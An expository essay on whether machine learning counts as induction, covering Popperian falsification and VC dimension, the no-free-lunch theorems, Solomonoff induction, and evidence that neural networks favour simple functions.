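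Counting does enter, as Pietsch's own mathematics makes clear. Suppose that a certain word comes next in a share $y$ of the training cases with a given context, and the model gives it probability $x$. The average cross-entropy is

$$-y \ln x - (1-y)\ln(1-x),$$

which is lowest when $x = y$. A well-trained model therefore tends to reproduce the frequencies in its training text. Using those frequencies to predict new text is Schurz's inductive prediction, a statistical form of enumerative induction. The more defensible claim is that variation in the text lets a model learn which words matter, and frequencies determine how much probability it assigns.

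The method of difference also needs controlled variation, and writers rarely change one word at a time. Pietsch gives the example of a learner that has seen only the "dog" sentence and "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'". Three words have changed, and the learner can't tell from the two sentences which of them turned "Hund" into "chat". A huge collection of text will contain many sentences that separate the possibilities, but nobody has made sure it contains the ones a learner needs. Some of the relevant circumstances, such as what the writer was thinking, are not in the text. Pietsch accepts that the homogeneity condition sometimes fails for this reason, and finds it natural that language models output probabilities rather than certainties.

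The difficulty gets worse when someone wants to draw conclusions about the world. In hospital notes, for example, the name of a certain drug might often come before the word "died" because doctors give the drug to their sickest patients. The name is a difference-maker for the text, and a model that raises the probability of "died" after it will predict the notes better. Yet withholding the drug might kill more people. Pietsch's own test of a causal relationship is whether people can use it to bring about or prevent an outcome, and the link between the drug and death fails that test. The model can pick up the right answer if the text also includes the report of a randomised trial, but then the researchers who ran the trial supplied the control.

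### Conjecture and refutation

Karl Popper would have objected to calling any of this induction. He argued that no number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes it. In his view, scientists guess at theories, try hard to refute them, and keep the ones that survive, rather than inferring theories from observations.

The most exact link between Popper and machine learning is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling each point plus or minus, it contains a hypothesis that labels them all correctly. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

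A straight line across a plane can serve as a rule that labels points on one side plus and points on the other minus. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. With any four points, at least one labelling is impossible. If the points are the corners of a convex four-sided figure, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from the other three. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 3.

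Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, connect statistical learning theory to refutation. Suppose someone claims that a line can separate the men in a population from the women on a graph of height and weight. Finding a line that works for three people at the corners of a triangle is no evidence for the claim, since one would have existed whatever their sexes. Finding one that works for a large sample is evidence, because the data could have ruled out every line. If the VC dimension is finite, statistical learning theory guarantees a minimum accuracy on future cases, at a chosen level of confidence. That minimum depends on the training error, the sample size and the VC dimension. The guarantee holds only if the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

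Popper had defined a dimension of his own that looks similar but behaves differently. It is the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, however they turn out. For straight lines it is 2, because three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus refute every line. Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with three body measurements, for which dividing planes have a VC dimension of 4. A woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist, and a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist would lie on a straight line with the man in the middle, so no plane could put both women on one side and the man on the other.

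A Popperian would look for a case that refutes the rule. Statistical learning theory usually assumes that the learner takes cases as they come, and studies how often it will be wrong. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, suggest that the two ideas differ because falsification is active and ordinary supervised learning is passive.

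Popper's ideas about simplicity don't apply straightforwardly to machine learning either. He linked a theory's testability to its number of adjustable parameters, and he regarded sine curves as simple. But rules that label a point by whether $\sin(bx)$ is positive have infinite VC dimension, even though $b$ is their only adjustable parameter. For suitable sets of points of any size, someone can match any labeling by choosing a suitably large $b$.

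Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, abandon the VC dimension for neural networks because large networks can fit almost any labelling and still predict new cases well. They find the Popperian element in the steps of training. At each step, gradient descent turns the network's current rule, $h_k$, into a new one, $h_{k+1}$. If the new rule has a lower average error on the training data, they count the old one as falsified. Gradient descent also tends to produce small connection strengths, which they interpret as a preference for simple rules. They compare this with Popper's advice to replace a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits.

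They use "falsified" to mean "rejected in favour of a better rival", following the philosopher Imre Lakatos. They also admit that the network goes over the same data repeatedly, whereas scientists collect new data and design severe tests. But gradient descent also does not normally test the new rule against the old one before adopting it. It calculates a direction from the data and takes a step, and a step calculated from a small batch of examples can increase the average error on the whole training set. The new rule is also not much of a conjecture, because the data determined which way to move. Pietsch similarly objects that Popper wanted bold hypotheses, while gradient descent slightly alters the one it has.

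Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, avoid these objections with a broader definition. They count any process as Popperian, or more exactly Darwinian, if it produces variant solutions by any means and keeps the better ones over time. Under this definition, deep learning consists of two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the connection strengths, and the outer loop reruns the inner one with different settings, such as the size of each adjustment.

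The outer loop does look like conjecture and refutation, because builders train several models, compare them and throw most of them away. But Nielson and Elton also count route-finding programs, chess programs and a single-celled paramecium that tries one direction after another until nothing blocks it as examples of this. Tenenbaum's model, the standard model of human induction, fits the definition too, since it begins with 5,083 variants and the examples eliminate most of them. So fitting the definition doesn't show that machine learning isn't inductive.

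Nielson and Elton do accept statistical induction, which estimates from a sample how common white swans are and offers no certainty. Most people in machine learning mean something close to this by "induction". Nielson and Elton reject what they call Baconian induction, a logical route from instances to universal laws, which they say does not exist. Statistical induction has the same limitation as the skin classifier. As they point out, a random sample of sixteenth-century European swans would have been 100% white, because the black ones were in Australia.

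We rely on astronomers' predictions of the next solar eclipse, as Corfield and colleagues note, but Popper had no account of how far we may trust a well-tested theory. People can drop the rules that have been refuted, but anyone who then relies on a surviving rule is inferring from its past performance that it will hold in the next case.

### Reliability as a common standard

In *Reliable reasoning*, Harman and Kulkarni (2007) treat the problem of induction partly as a question about reliability, which they measure by the percentage of errors a method can be expected to make. Statistical learning theory studies this quantity. This measure can apply to a doctor as well as to a program because it doesn't depend on how either reaches a diagnosis.

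A small calculation shows how such a theory supports a surviving rule. Take Tenenbaum's 5,083 rules and suppose that one of them is correct. The learner draws numbers at random, finds out whether the computer program accepts each one, and drops every rule that gets an answer wrong. A rule that errs on at least 10% of numbers has a probability of at most $0.9^n$ of surviving $n$ draws. The probability that any such rule survives is therefore at most

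$$5{,}083 \times 0.9^{\,n},$$

which falls below 5% at $n = 110$. So after 110 draws the learner can pick any survivor and be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 10% of numbers. The method is Popper's elimination, but the confidence comes from the i.i.d. assumption.

People settled on powers of two after four examples, while the guarantee requires 110. They had the extra information that all four were random draws from the accepted numbers, and they favored rules they found more natural. The guarantee requires so many examples because it holds whichever of the 5,083 rules is correct. Statistical learning theory can set a standard for both kinds of learner, but this kind of guarantee does not explain how people learn a rule from so few examples.

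Harman and Kulkarni also discuss transduction, in which a learner goes directly from old cases to new ones without first settling on a general rule. Pietsch is somewhat sympathetic to describing neural networks this way, since their rules are too complicated for anyone to state. Tenenbaum's players may have done something similar after seeing only the example 16, when they could rate 17 against 87 without having decided on a rule.

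### Where people and machines differ

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists several differences between people and statistical learning systems. People learn from a few examples, cope with conditions unlike those they learned in, and combine familiar parts in new ways, as when a child who knows "jump" and "twice" understands "jump twice". Statistical systems can handle far more data and more complicated patterns than people can. People tend to reason about causes, while the systems typically rely on correlations.

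The difference in how many examples people and models need may be one of degree. Ilievski and colleagues attribute the human advantage to common-sense expectations that come from evolution, experience or both. Someone playing the number game has done years of arithmetic before seeing the number 16. A language model that picks up a pattern from three examples in a prompt has already been trained on billions of words, so a fair comparison would have to include what each learner started with.

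Causal reasoning is a better candidate for a difference in kind. Suppose two switches in an unfamiliar house always went up and down together in a log. A person in the house can flip one switch alone to see what it does, but a learner that has only the log can't separate their effects, however long the log is. The drug in the hospital notes raised the same difficulty for Pietsch, and Corfield and colleagues drew the same contrast between active and passive learning.

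This difference is in how evidence is gathered, however, and it doesn't always separate people from machines. An astronomer can't move a star to see what happens. Builders can let a program choose its own experiments, and Buchholz and Raidl recommend training networks on a stream of new data chosen to expose their weaknesses. The contrast holds for models trained only on records that other people made.

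### What would decide between the readings

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same kind of inference. Harman and Kulkarni's standard applies to any method that makes errors, so it cannot show that two methods are alike. The other two readings make checkable claims about how training works.

Builders could test whether variety matters more than quantity by training two copies of a model on text in which two words always occur together. They could then give one copy a thousand more sentences of the same sort, and the other ten sentences in which only one of the two words appears. If the ten sentences help more with new combinations, bare counting does not describe how the model learns. That result would not establish Pietsch's view over a Bayesian one, because a Bayesian would also expect the ten sentences to help more, since competing rules make different predictions about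 them.

The Popperian reading depends on whether training includes a step in which a rule is tested and can fail. Gradient descent in its usual form has no such step. Builders who compare finished models do carry one out, so Popper's account describes their work better than it describes the network's training.

The number game offers a more direct comparison with people. An experimenter could tell a learner that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are random draws from the accepted numbers. In a second version, the experimenter picks those four numbers first and then checks that the program accepts each one. The size principle applies only to the first version. In the second, both rules would accept all four numbers, so the results give no reason to prefer "powers of two" to "even numbers". If Tenenbaum is right, people should be more confident of "powers of two" in the first version, and a learner that makes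 the same inference should show the same difference.

Even then, matching answers could come from different procedures. A language model's training data may include descriptions of Tenenbaum's experiment, and the model could then give the human answer for 16, 8, 2 and 64 from memory. The experimenter would need fresh examples, such as 81, 3 and 27, and would also have to vary the account of where they came from. Ilievski and colleagues think matching results are enough for people and AI systems to work together well.

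## Can anything learn from data without prior assumptions?

The players in Tenenbaum's number game could settle on powers of two after four examples because they started with assumptions about which rules were plausible. Mitchell's mushroom example suggested that every learner needs such assumptions. In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this observation into the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert took them to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good when averaged over all possible situations.

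### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with an example. Someone is served oatmeal on three mornings. Each morning, before tasting it, they predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only how it tasted on earlier days. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories, from TTT to NNN.

A learning algorithm here is a complete set of instructions for making these predictions. It needs one prediction for the first morning, one for each of the two possible histories by the second morning, and one for each of the four possible histories by the third. That makes seven predictions with two options each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible algorithms.

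Take the algorithm that predicts T on the first morning and afterwards predicts whatever happened the day before. It makes no mistakes if the history is TTT, and it is wrong every day if the history is NTN. It makes one mistake in three of the other histories (TTN, TNN and NNN) and two mistakes in the remaining three. Its average error is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \cdot 1}{8} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

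The other 127 algorithms have exactly the same totals, because for any algorithm, each pattern of hits and misses matches exactly one history. If the pattern is "right, wrong, right", the first "right" determines what happened on the first day, because the algorithm's first prediction is fixed. The first day's outcome fixes the second prediction, so "wrong" determines what happened on the second day, and the third day follows in the same way. Of the eight patterns, one has no misses, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Someone who always expects the opposite of yesterday therefore does as well on average as someone who expects the same again.

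The general theorem is about supervised learning with two possible labels, 0 and 1. The number of possible inputs is finite or countable, the training examples are i.i.d., and some inputs do not appear among them. Let $p_x$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label 1. The theorem averages over every way the labels could depend on the inputs, drawing each $p_x$ independently and evenly from the range 0 to 1. Then for every learning algorithm $A$,

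$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{2},$$

where $S$ is the training sample and $L_{\text{unseen}}$ is the error rate on inputs outside the sample. The proof is short. Since the draws are independent, the labels in the sample carry no information about $p_x$ for an unseen input. The average value of $p_x$ is one half, so either guess is wrong half the time.

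The result may not hold if we measure error by something other than the number of mistakes. It also applies only to what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call data-only algorithms, which take no input except training data.

### Are all algorithms equally good?

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The builder trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that makes the most mistakes. According to the theorems, there is no a priori reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis.

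This depends entirely on the averaging. Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty for 100 days in a row. Exactly two possible 101-day histories begin this way, one ending with a tasty bowl and the other with a bad one. If every history has equal weight, the chance of a tasty bowl tomorrow is 50%, and would still be 50% after a million tasty bowls. So anyone who weights the histories equally has decided in advance that the past is no guide to the future. Rao, Gordon and Spears made this objection in 1995, describing the equal weighting as the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

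Equal weights can look like the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. But here is another choice that looks just as neutral. Assume that the kitchen has some fixed probability of producing a tasty bowl, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $k$ tasty bowls in $n$ days, the probability of another is then

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which for 100 out of 100 is $101/102$, or about 99%. Two ways of expressing ignorance give 50% and 99%, so neither is free of assumptions. Schurz, who has disputed the theorems' significance with Wolpert, calls people who weight all histories equally strongly biased, because they are certain beforehand that the world is irregular.

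Wolpert answered that some weightings favour algorithm A and others algorithm B, but the algorithms come out equal again if we average over all the weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the problem up a level, because giving all the weightings equal weight also needs a defence.

Wolpert also held that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the true weighting favours it. Several critics accepted this burden of proof and answered that our world does have strong regularities. But Wolpert denied only that anyone could prove, without assumptions, that some algorithms do better in practice, and an appeal to the world's regularity is an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own assumption. They also question whether it means anything to assign probabilities to whole learning situations. Wolpert seems to have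 physical chances in mind, but it is unclear what process could have drawn our situation from all the possible ones.

I.i.d. data and a fair average therefore do not imply that all algorithms are equally good. A weaker claim is still true: for any data-only algorithm, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version of this in a standard textbook. Suppose all inputs are equally common and the learner sees at most half of them. Averaged over every possible labelling, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all inputs, so some labelling must produce an error of at least a quarter. An algorithm that always outputs that labelling would make no mistakes there. The proof uses equal weights only to show that a bad case exists, so the result doesn't depend on how likely that case is.

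### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard algorithms are not data-only, because they combine a general rule with a separately chosen bias, a division Sterkenburg also used against Johnson. They call the bias, such as a hypothesis class or a Bayesian prior, a "model", and algorithms that need one "model-dependent". (This model is an input to the algorithm, not the trained model it outputs.) We can ask whether such an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it gets, but it makes little sense to ask whether the algorithm suits the world, because that depends on the model.

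For cross-validation the answer is yes. In the simplest version, the builder has $m$ candidate algorithms and $n$ examples, trains every candidate on the first half of the examples, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the second half. If the examples are i.i.d., the expected error of the result is higher than that of the best candidate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With 100 candidates and 20,000 examples, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the margin for the skin classifier's test score. Having more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will score well by luck, but the margin grows slowly. With 10,000 candidates, it would be about 2.1 points.

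The same argument, reversed, shows that anti-cross-validation has an expected error within 1.5 percentage points of the worst candidate's. If the best candidate errs on 5% of cases and the worst on 60%, cross-validation has an expected error of at most 6.5%, and anti-cross-validation of at least 58.5%.

Anti-cross-validation can still do better occasionally, but by at most 3 points. It can have the lower error only if the worst candidate's error minus 1.5 points is below the best candidate's error plus 1.5 points, so all the candidates must lie within 3 points of each other. A builder who uses cross-validation therefore risks losing at most 3 points and may gain far more. The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because, if we weight all situations equally, we should expect every candidate to be wrong about half the time, and then it hardly matters which one the builder keeps.

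Wolpert counts errors only on unseen inputs, whereas the guarantee counts them on all inputs, but this rarely makes much difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, with every combination equally common. With fewer than a million training examples, the expected difference between the two measures is less than one in a million.

The guarantee does not justify the choice of candidates. If all 100 are useless, cross-validation finds the least useless one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the more general point that a method can be justified relative to a hypothesis class, but no class works well in every situation. The guarantee also does not justify the i.i.d. assumption, just as the skin classifier's test score did not.

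A builder can defend a model with earlier evidence, but the inference from that evidence needs assumptions too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Sober accuses Hume of confusing "every induction needs some assumption" with "there is one assumption that every induction needs". If inductions rest on many local assumptions, as John Norton also holds, nobody has to defend a single principle that nature is uniform. Okasha finds relying on local assumptions less troubling than Hume's circle, because people can at least question them one at a time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that this view is closer to how research works, but they think it replaces the circle with a regress that soon leads out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction.

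Their account also fits some algorithms better than others, as they acknowledge. It is least helpful for large neural networks, the systems people now use most. Much of such a network's bias comes from the training procedure rather than the hypothesis class, so its builders cannot easily state the model on which their method's justification depends.

### A bias toward short programs

Some researchers hope for a single bias that would serve for every problem, so that nobody would have to choose a model. The most developed proposal is due to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Imagine a computer that runs a program chosen by coin flips and prints a sequence of 0s and 1s. Any particular program that is $l$ bits long comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. A guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the Solomonoff probability of a sequence $x$ as the probability that the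 output starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the computer, and the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$. To predict the next digit, we compare the probability of $x$ followed by 1 with that of $x$ followed by 0. If 1 means a tasty bowl, "print 1 forever" predicts that every bowl will be tasty, and it is a very short program. "Print 1 a hundred times and then 0 forever" has to include the number 100, so it is normally longer and has less weight. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, but shorter ones have more.

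A simple piece of algebra explains the appeal of such mixtures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a predictor $\xi$ that combines many others, giving predictor $\mu_i$ the weight $w_i$. Since $\xi$ is a weighted sum, $\xi(x) \geq w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every sequence $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The term on the left is the mixture's total error on the sequence, measured by cross-entropy in bits. If a rule has a weight of $2^{-50}$, the mixture's total error is at most 50 bits more than that rule's, even after a billion predictions. A mixture that includes every computable predictor can match any of them in this sense. If a computable process generates the data, this mixture's predictions also converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities. Based on such results, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*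 claims that Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of choosing a prior.

Sterkenburg disagrees, because the convergence result assumes that some computable process generates the data, which is itself an inductive assumption. A defender can reply that people can only use computable methods anyway, so a predictor that matches all of them is good enough. But then the predictor should be computable too, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can match every computable method.

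No computer can run a universal predictor, meaning one that does well on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, the builder calculates the probability the predictor assigns to a 1, then adds a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so another program can predict it perfectly. Yet the original predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half. Any program that approximates a universal predictor will therefore predict some computable sequences badly.

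Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "grue", the rule that all emeralds are grue could be shorter than the rule that they are all green. The choice of the computer $U$, known as the reference machine, therefore raises Goodman's riddle again.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. It also suggests putting prior knowledge at the front of the sequence, in the extreme case all of science, so that the sequence is never short. But no amount of data is enough for every machine, because for any sequence and any continuation, someone can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. Adding all of science would help a great deal in practice, but it would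 also bring back a large body of assumptions and results that people had worked out.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that the usual replies to objections do not work well together. A defender can answer worries about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and worries about computability by settling for a computable approximation. But different computable approximations do not always converge, so the method that people could run loses the property that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless.

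### Is real data simple enough?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) defend a general bias on different grounds. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, they argue that Wolpert's average is irrelevant to practice because it consists almost entirely of data unlike any that people actually meet. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost no random sequence has a short program. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

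They prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which makes the connection with learning explicit. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can compress them, because someone who has the classifier needs less additional information to recover the labels. Random labels cannot be compressed much, so no classifier that is small relative to the data can predict them much better than chance. For a million coin-flip labels, a classifier that can be written in 10,000 bits could reduce the average cross-entropy by only about 1%.

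Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of several tables of data and two well-known image collections, and most came out far smaller than random labels would. They also turned each column of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into a pixel, and trained convolutional networks on the resulting images. Nearby pixels in these images had no special relation, so the networks' built-in assumptions about vision did not help. The networks still predicted well, which the researchers attribute to a general preference for simple solutions. The researchers also report such a preference in language models, including untrained ones.

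They conclude that people could automate much of the work of choosing a model. They calculate that even if a builder picked one of 100 million models by its error on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a probability above 99% that this error would be within 3.4 percentage points of the model's error on new data.

Goldblum and colleagues compressed real data sets, which is a good reason not to use Wolpert's theorem as an argument against general-purpose learning systems. But learning still requires an assumption, because people had already collected all of those data sets, and concluding that future data will be compressible too is an induction. The sample is probably also selective, since people tend to collect and label data when they expect to find a pattern.

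Compressibility is also a weak condition. Putnam's sequence is highly compressible, because a short program can generate it from the predictor's own code, but the predictor still fails on it. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms because they can do only limited computation on each input. Compressibility therefore suggests that the data contain a pattern, but it does not solve Goodman's riddle.

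### Failure without averages

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves negative results that do not require weighting situations, and so avoid the main objection to Wolpert. In Belot's setup, a learner predicts each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. If a method makes no mistakes after the fortieth digit, for example, then the first forty digits and the method's predictions determine the whole sequence. Each sequence it succeeds on therefore corresponds to a finite string of digits. There are only countably many such strings, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number this way.

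Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite digit and succeeds only where the original fails. Every method can also be improved. Given a countable list of extra sequences, we can build a new method that learns them and everything the original learned. After each mistake, it switches between the original method and one that learns the listed sequences. So no method is best, but some are strictly better than others, which contradicts the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent.

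Demanding that mistakes stop completely may be too strict. A weaker standard lets a method make mistakes forever, as long as their share of all predictions falls to zero. Each method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these are still rare in a topological sense, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence by as many digits as they like. The first wants the method to succeed and the second wants it to fail. After each of the first player's turns, the second adds enough digits that the method predicts wrongly to bring the share of mistakes up to at least half. Their share never falls to zero, so the second player always wins. Similar results hold for methods that give probabilities, and for computable methods that face only computable sequences.

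A set of sequences can be rare in this topological sense and still be probable. For example, the sequences in which half the digits are 1s in the long run are rare, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. We therefore can't infer from Belot's results how likely a method is to fail in the actual world. The results also concern a setting in which any sequence is possible. Belot points out that learning becomes easy if we know, for instance, that every digit comes from the same biased coin. He concludes that adopting a method means making "a bet about what the world is like".

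### Does the bias have to be human?

The theorems do not imply that every learning system must contain human assumptions. They concern the relation between data and predictions, and they hold however an algorithm came to have its bias. If we drew one of the 128 oatmeal algorithms at random, it would have a bias, since it would predict one history perfectly and get another completely wrong, but the bias would not reflect what anybody believed about oatmeal. A builder who let a computer pick from 100 million models would be in a similar position, although someone would still have to write the list and decide how to score the results.

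The theorems also do not favour human assumptions over others. If people's expectations about a sequence follow a fixed rule, that rule has an evil twin too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems may not apply to everyday reasoning, since it might not follow any fixed rule, but that would not show that human biases are better.

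## When many rules fit the data, do neural networks choose the ones people would?

A neural network can usually fit its training data with any of a huge number of rules, which give the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs on new cases. The nineteen polynomials that fitted the same three points were a small example. Training produces only one of these rules, so experimenters can check which one it is and whether people would extend the same examples in the same way.

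### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and replaced the label on every training picture with a random one. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million adjustable connections learned all the random labels, but it classified only 9.8% of new photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. When they trained the same network on the true labels with the same settings, it again got every training picture right, and it classified 86% of new ones correctly.

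Similarly, a network matched 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks could also memorise labels for pictures of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels.

This is a puzzle for statistical learning theory, whose guarantee for straight lines depended on the possibility that no line would fit the data. Fitting the true labels is no such test for a network that can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network needs only $2n + d$ adjustable connections to produce every possible labelling of $n$ pictures of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 connections would be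 enough, and the network in the experiment had sixteen times as many.

Another candidate explanation was that builders often add devices that discourage complicated rules, such as a penalty on large connection strengths. But these devices raised the network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures only from about 86% to 89%. On ImageNet, a network still matched about 90% of the random labels with them on.

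The experiment rules out the idea that neural networks do well because their hypothesis class has no room for bad rules. Their success can still be explained, because a huge hypothesis class also contains good rules, and an algorithm may reliably arrive at them. A more recent study, *Memorization in image classification* (2026), reports that networks which have memorised the same random labels give substantially different answers on unseen inputs. By contrast, two networks that have learned the true CIFAR-10 labels and are each 86% accurate must agree on at least 72% of new pictures, because each is wrong on only 14%.

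Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient descent favours some rules over others, and showed how this happens in a simple case. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, every step changes them by the same amount, so gradient descent ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the first input is later 1 and the second is 0, the model predicts 1, whereas the solution $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0$, which fits the training data equally well, would have predicted 2. A person who had only seen examples where both inputs were 1 might refuse to guess. Zhang and colleagues did not think this fully explained why some networks do better than others, but it shows that a training procedure can determine a model's prediction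 where the data don't, even if nobody has considered the case.

### A preference for simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) look for the preference in the network itself. Their problem is Mitchell's mushroom problem with seven yes-or-no features instead of three, which is small enough to analyse thoroughly. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible rules. The network trains on 64 inputs and then predicts the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ rules fit any given training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

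The researchers measured how simple a rule is by writing its 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of 0s and 1s, then calculating the string's complexity with a method related to file compression. A rule that copies the first feature, for example, produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is a very simple string. A string from 128 coin flips would almost always be complex.

They then set the network's connection strengths at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which rule the network computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. If $K(f)$ is the complexity of rule $f$, its probability was at most about

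$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length, but nobody had programmed it into the network. Many more settings of the connections happen to produce simple rules than complex ones.

Earlier researchers had found the same tendency toward simple rules, but they couldn't tell whether it was why networks predict well, because they couldn't change it much. Mingard and colleagues weakened it in a certain type of network by drawing the initial connection strengths from a wider range. They trained a normal version and one with the weakened tendency until both fitted all 64 examples. When the correct rule was simple, the normal version made far fewer mistakes on the other 64 inputs. It often settled on an even simpler rule than the correct one, while the other version typically settled on one that was too complex.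 When the correct rule was very complex, both versions did badly.

The weakened version still had a strong preference. The researchers estimate that it gave the simplest rules about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. This was not enough, because the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Suppose each rule has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$. All the rules of complexity $K$ together then have a probability proportional to

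$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel, and the network is as likely to produce a rule of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. If $\alpha = 0.9$, the network is $2^{8}$, or 256, times as likely to produce a rule of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. In the normal network, the two effects nearly cancelled.

This also helps with Zhang and colleagues' puzzle, because a large range of possible rules does little harm if the learner rarely uses most of them. In another test, Mingard and colleagues excluded every rule above a certain complexity, then gradually raised the limit. The learner that picked at random among the fitting rules got steadily worse as the limit rose, but the normal network's error barely changed once the limit was high enough to include the correct rule.

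To test whether gradient descent was the main source of the preference, the researchers calculated how complex the learned rules would be if the preference came only from the random settings of the connections. They took the probability of each level of complexity under random settings and adjusted it for how likely rules at that level were to fit the examples. The results matched the complexity of the trained networks' rules well, for both versions and several correct rules. So in this system gradient descent mostly ends at rules that were already common among random settings.

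The evidence from real pictures is less direct, because the systems involved were too large for the full calculation. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks with the weakened preference again did worse on new pictures, and their disadvantage shrank when the researchers corrupted some of the labels. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks predict new cases at all. They think that the differences between good and better networks, and much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4, probably come from other biases, including some that training introduces. A preference for simplicity helps only if the correct rule is fairly simple, an assumption that Goldblum and colleagues defended by compressing real data.

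Although nobody wrote this preference in, builders have spent decades dropping designs that predicted badly, which would tend to leave designs that have it.

### Simple for whom?

People like simple explanations too, but they and networks may still choose different rules, because a rule can be simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another, as Goodman's "grue" showed. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a string of answers, while for photographs they estimated how densely the boundaries between the network's categories are packed. Neither measure involves objects, causes or anything else that people usually mention when they call an explanation simple.

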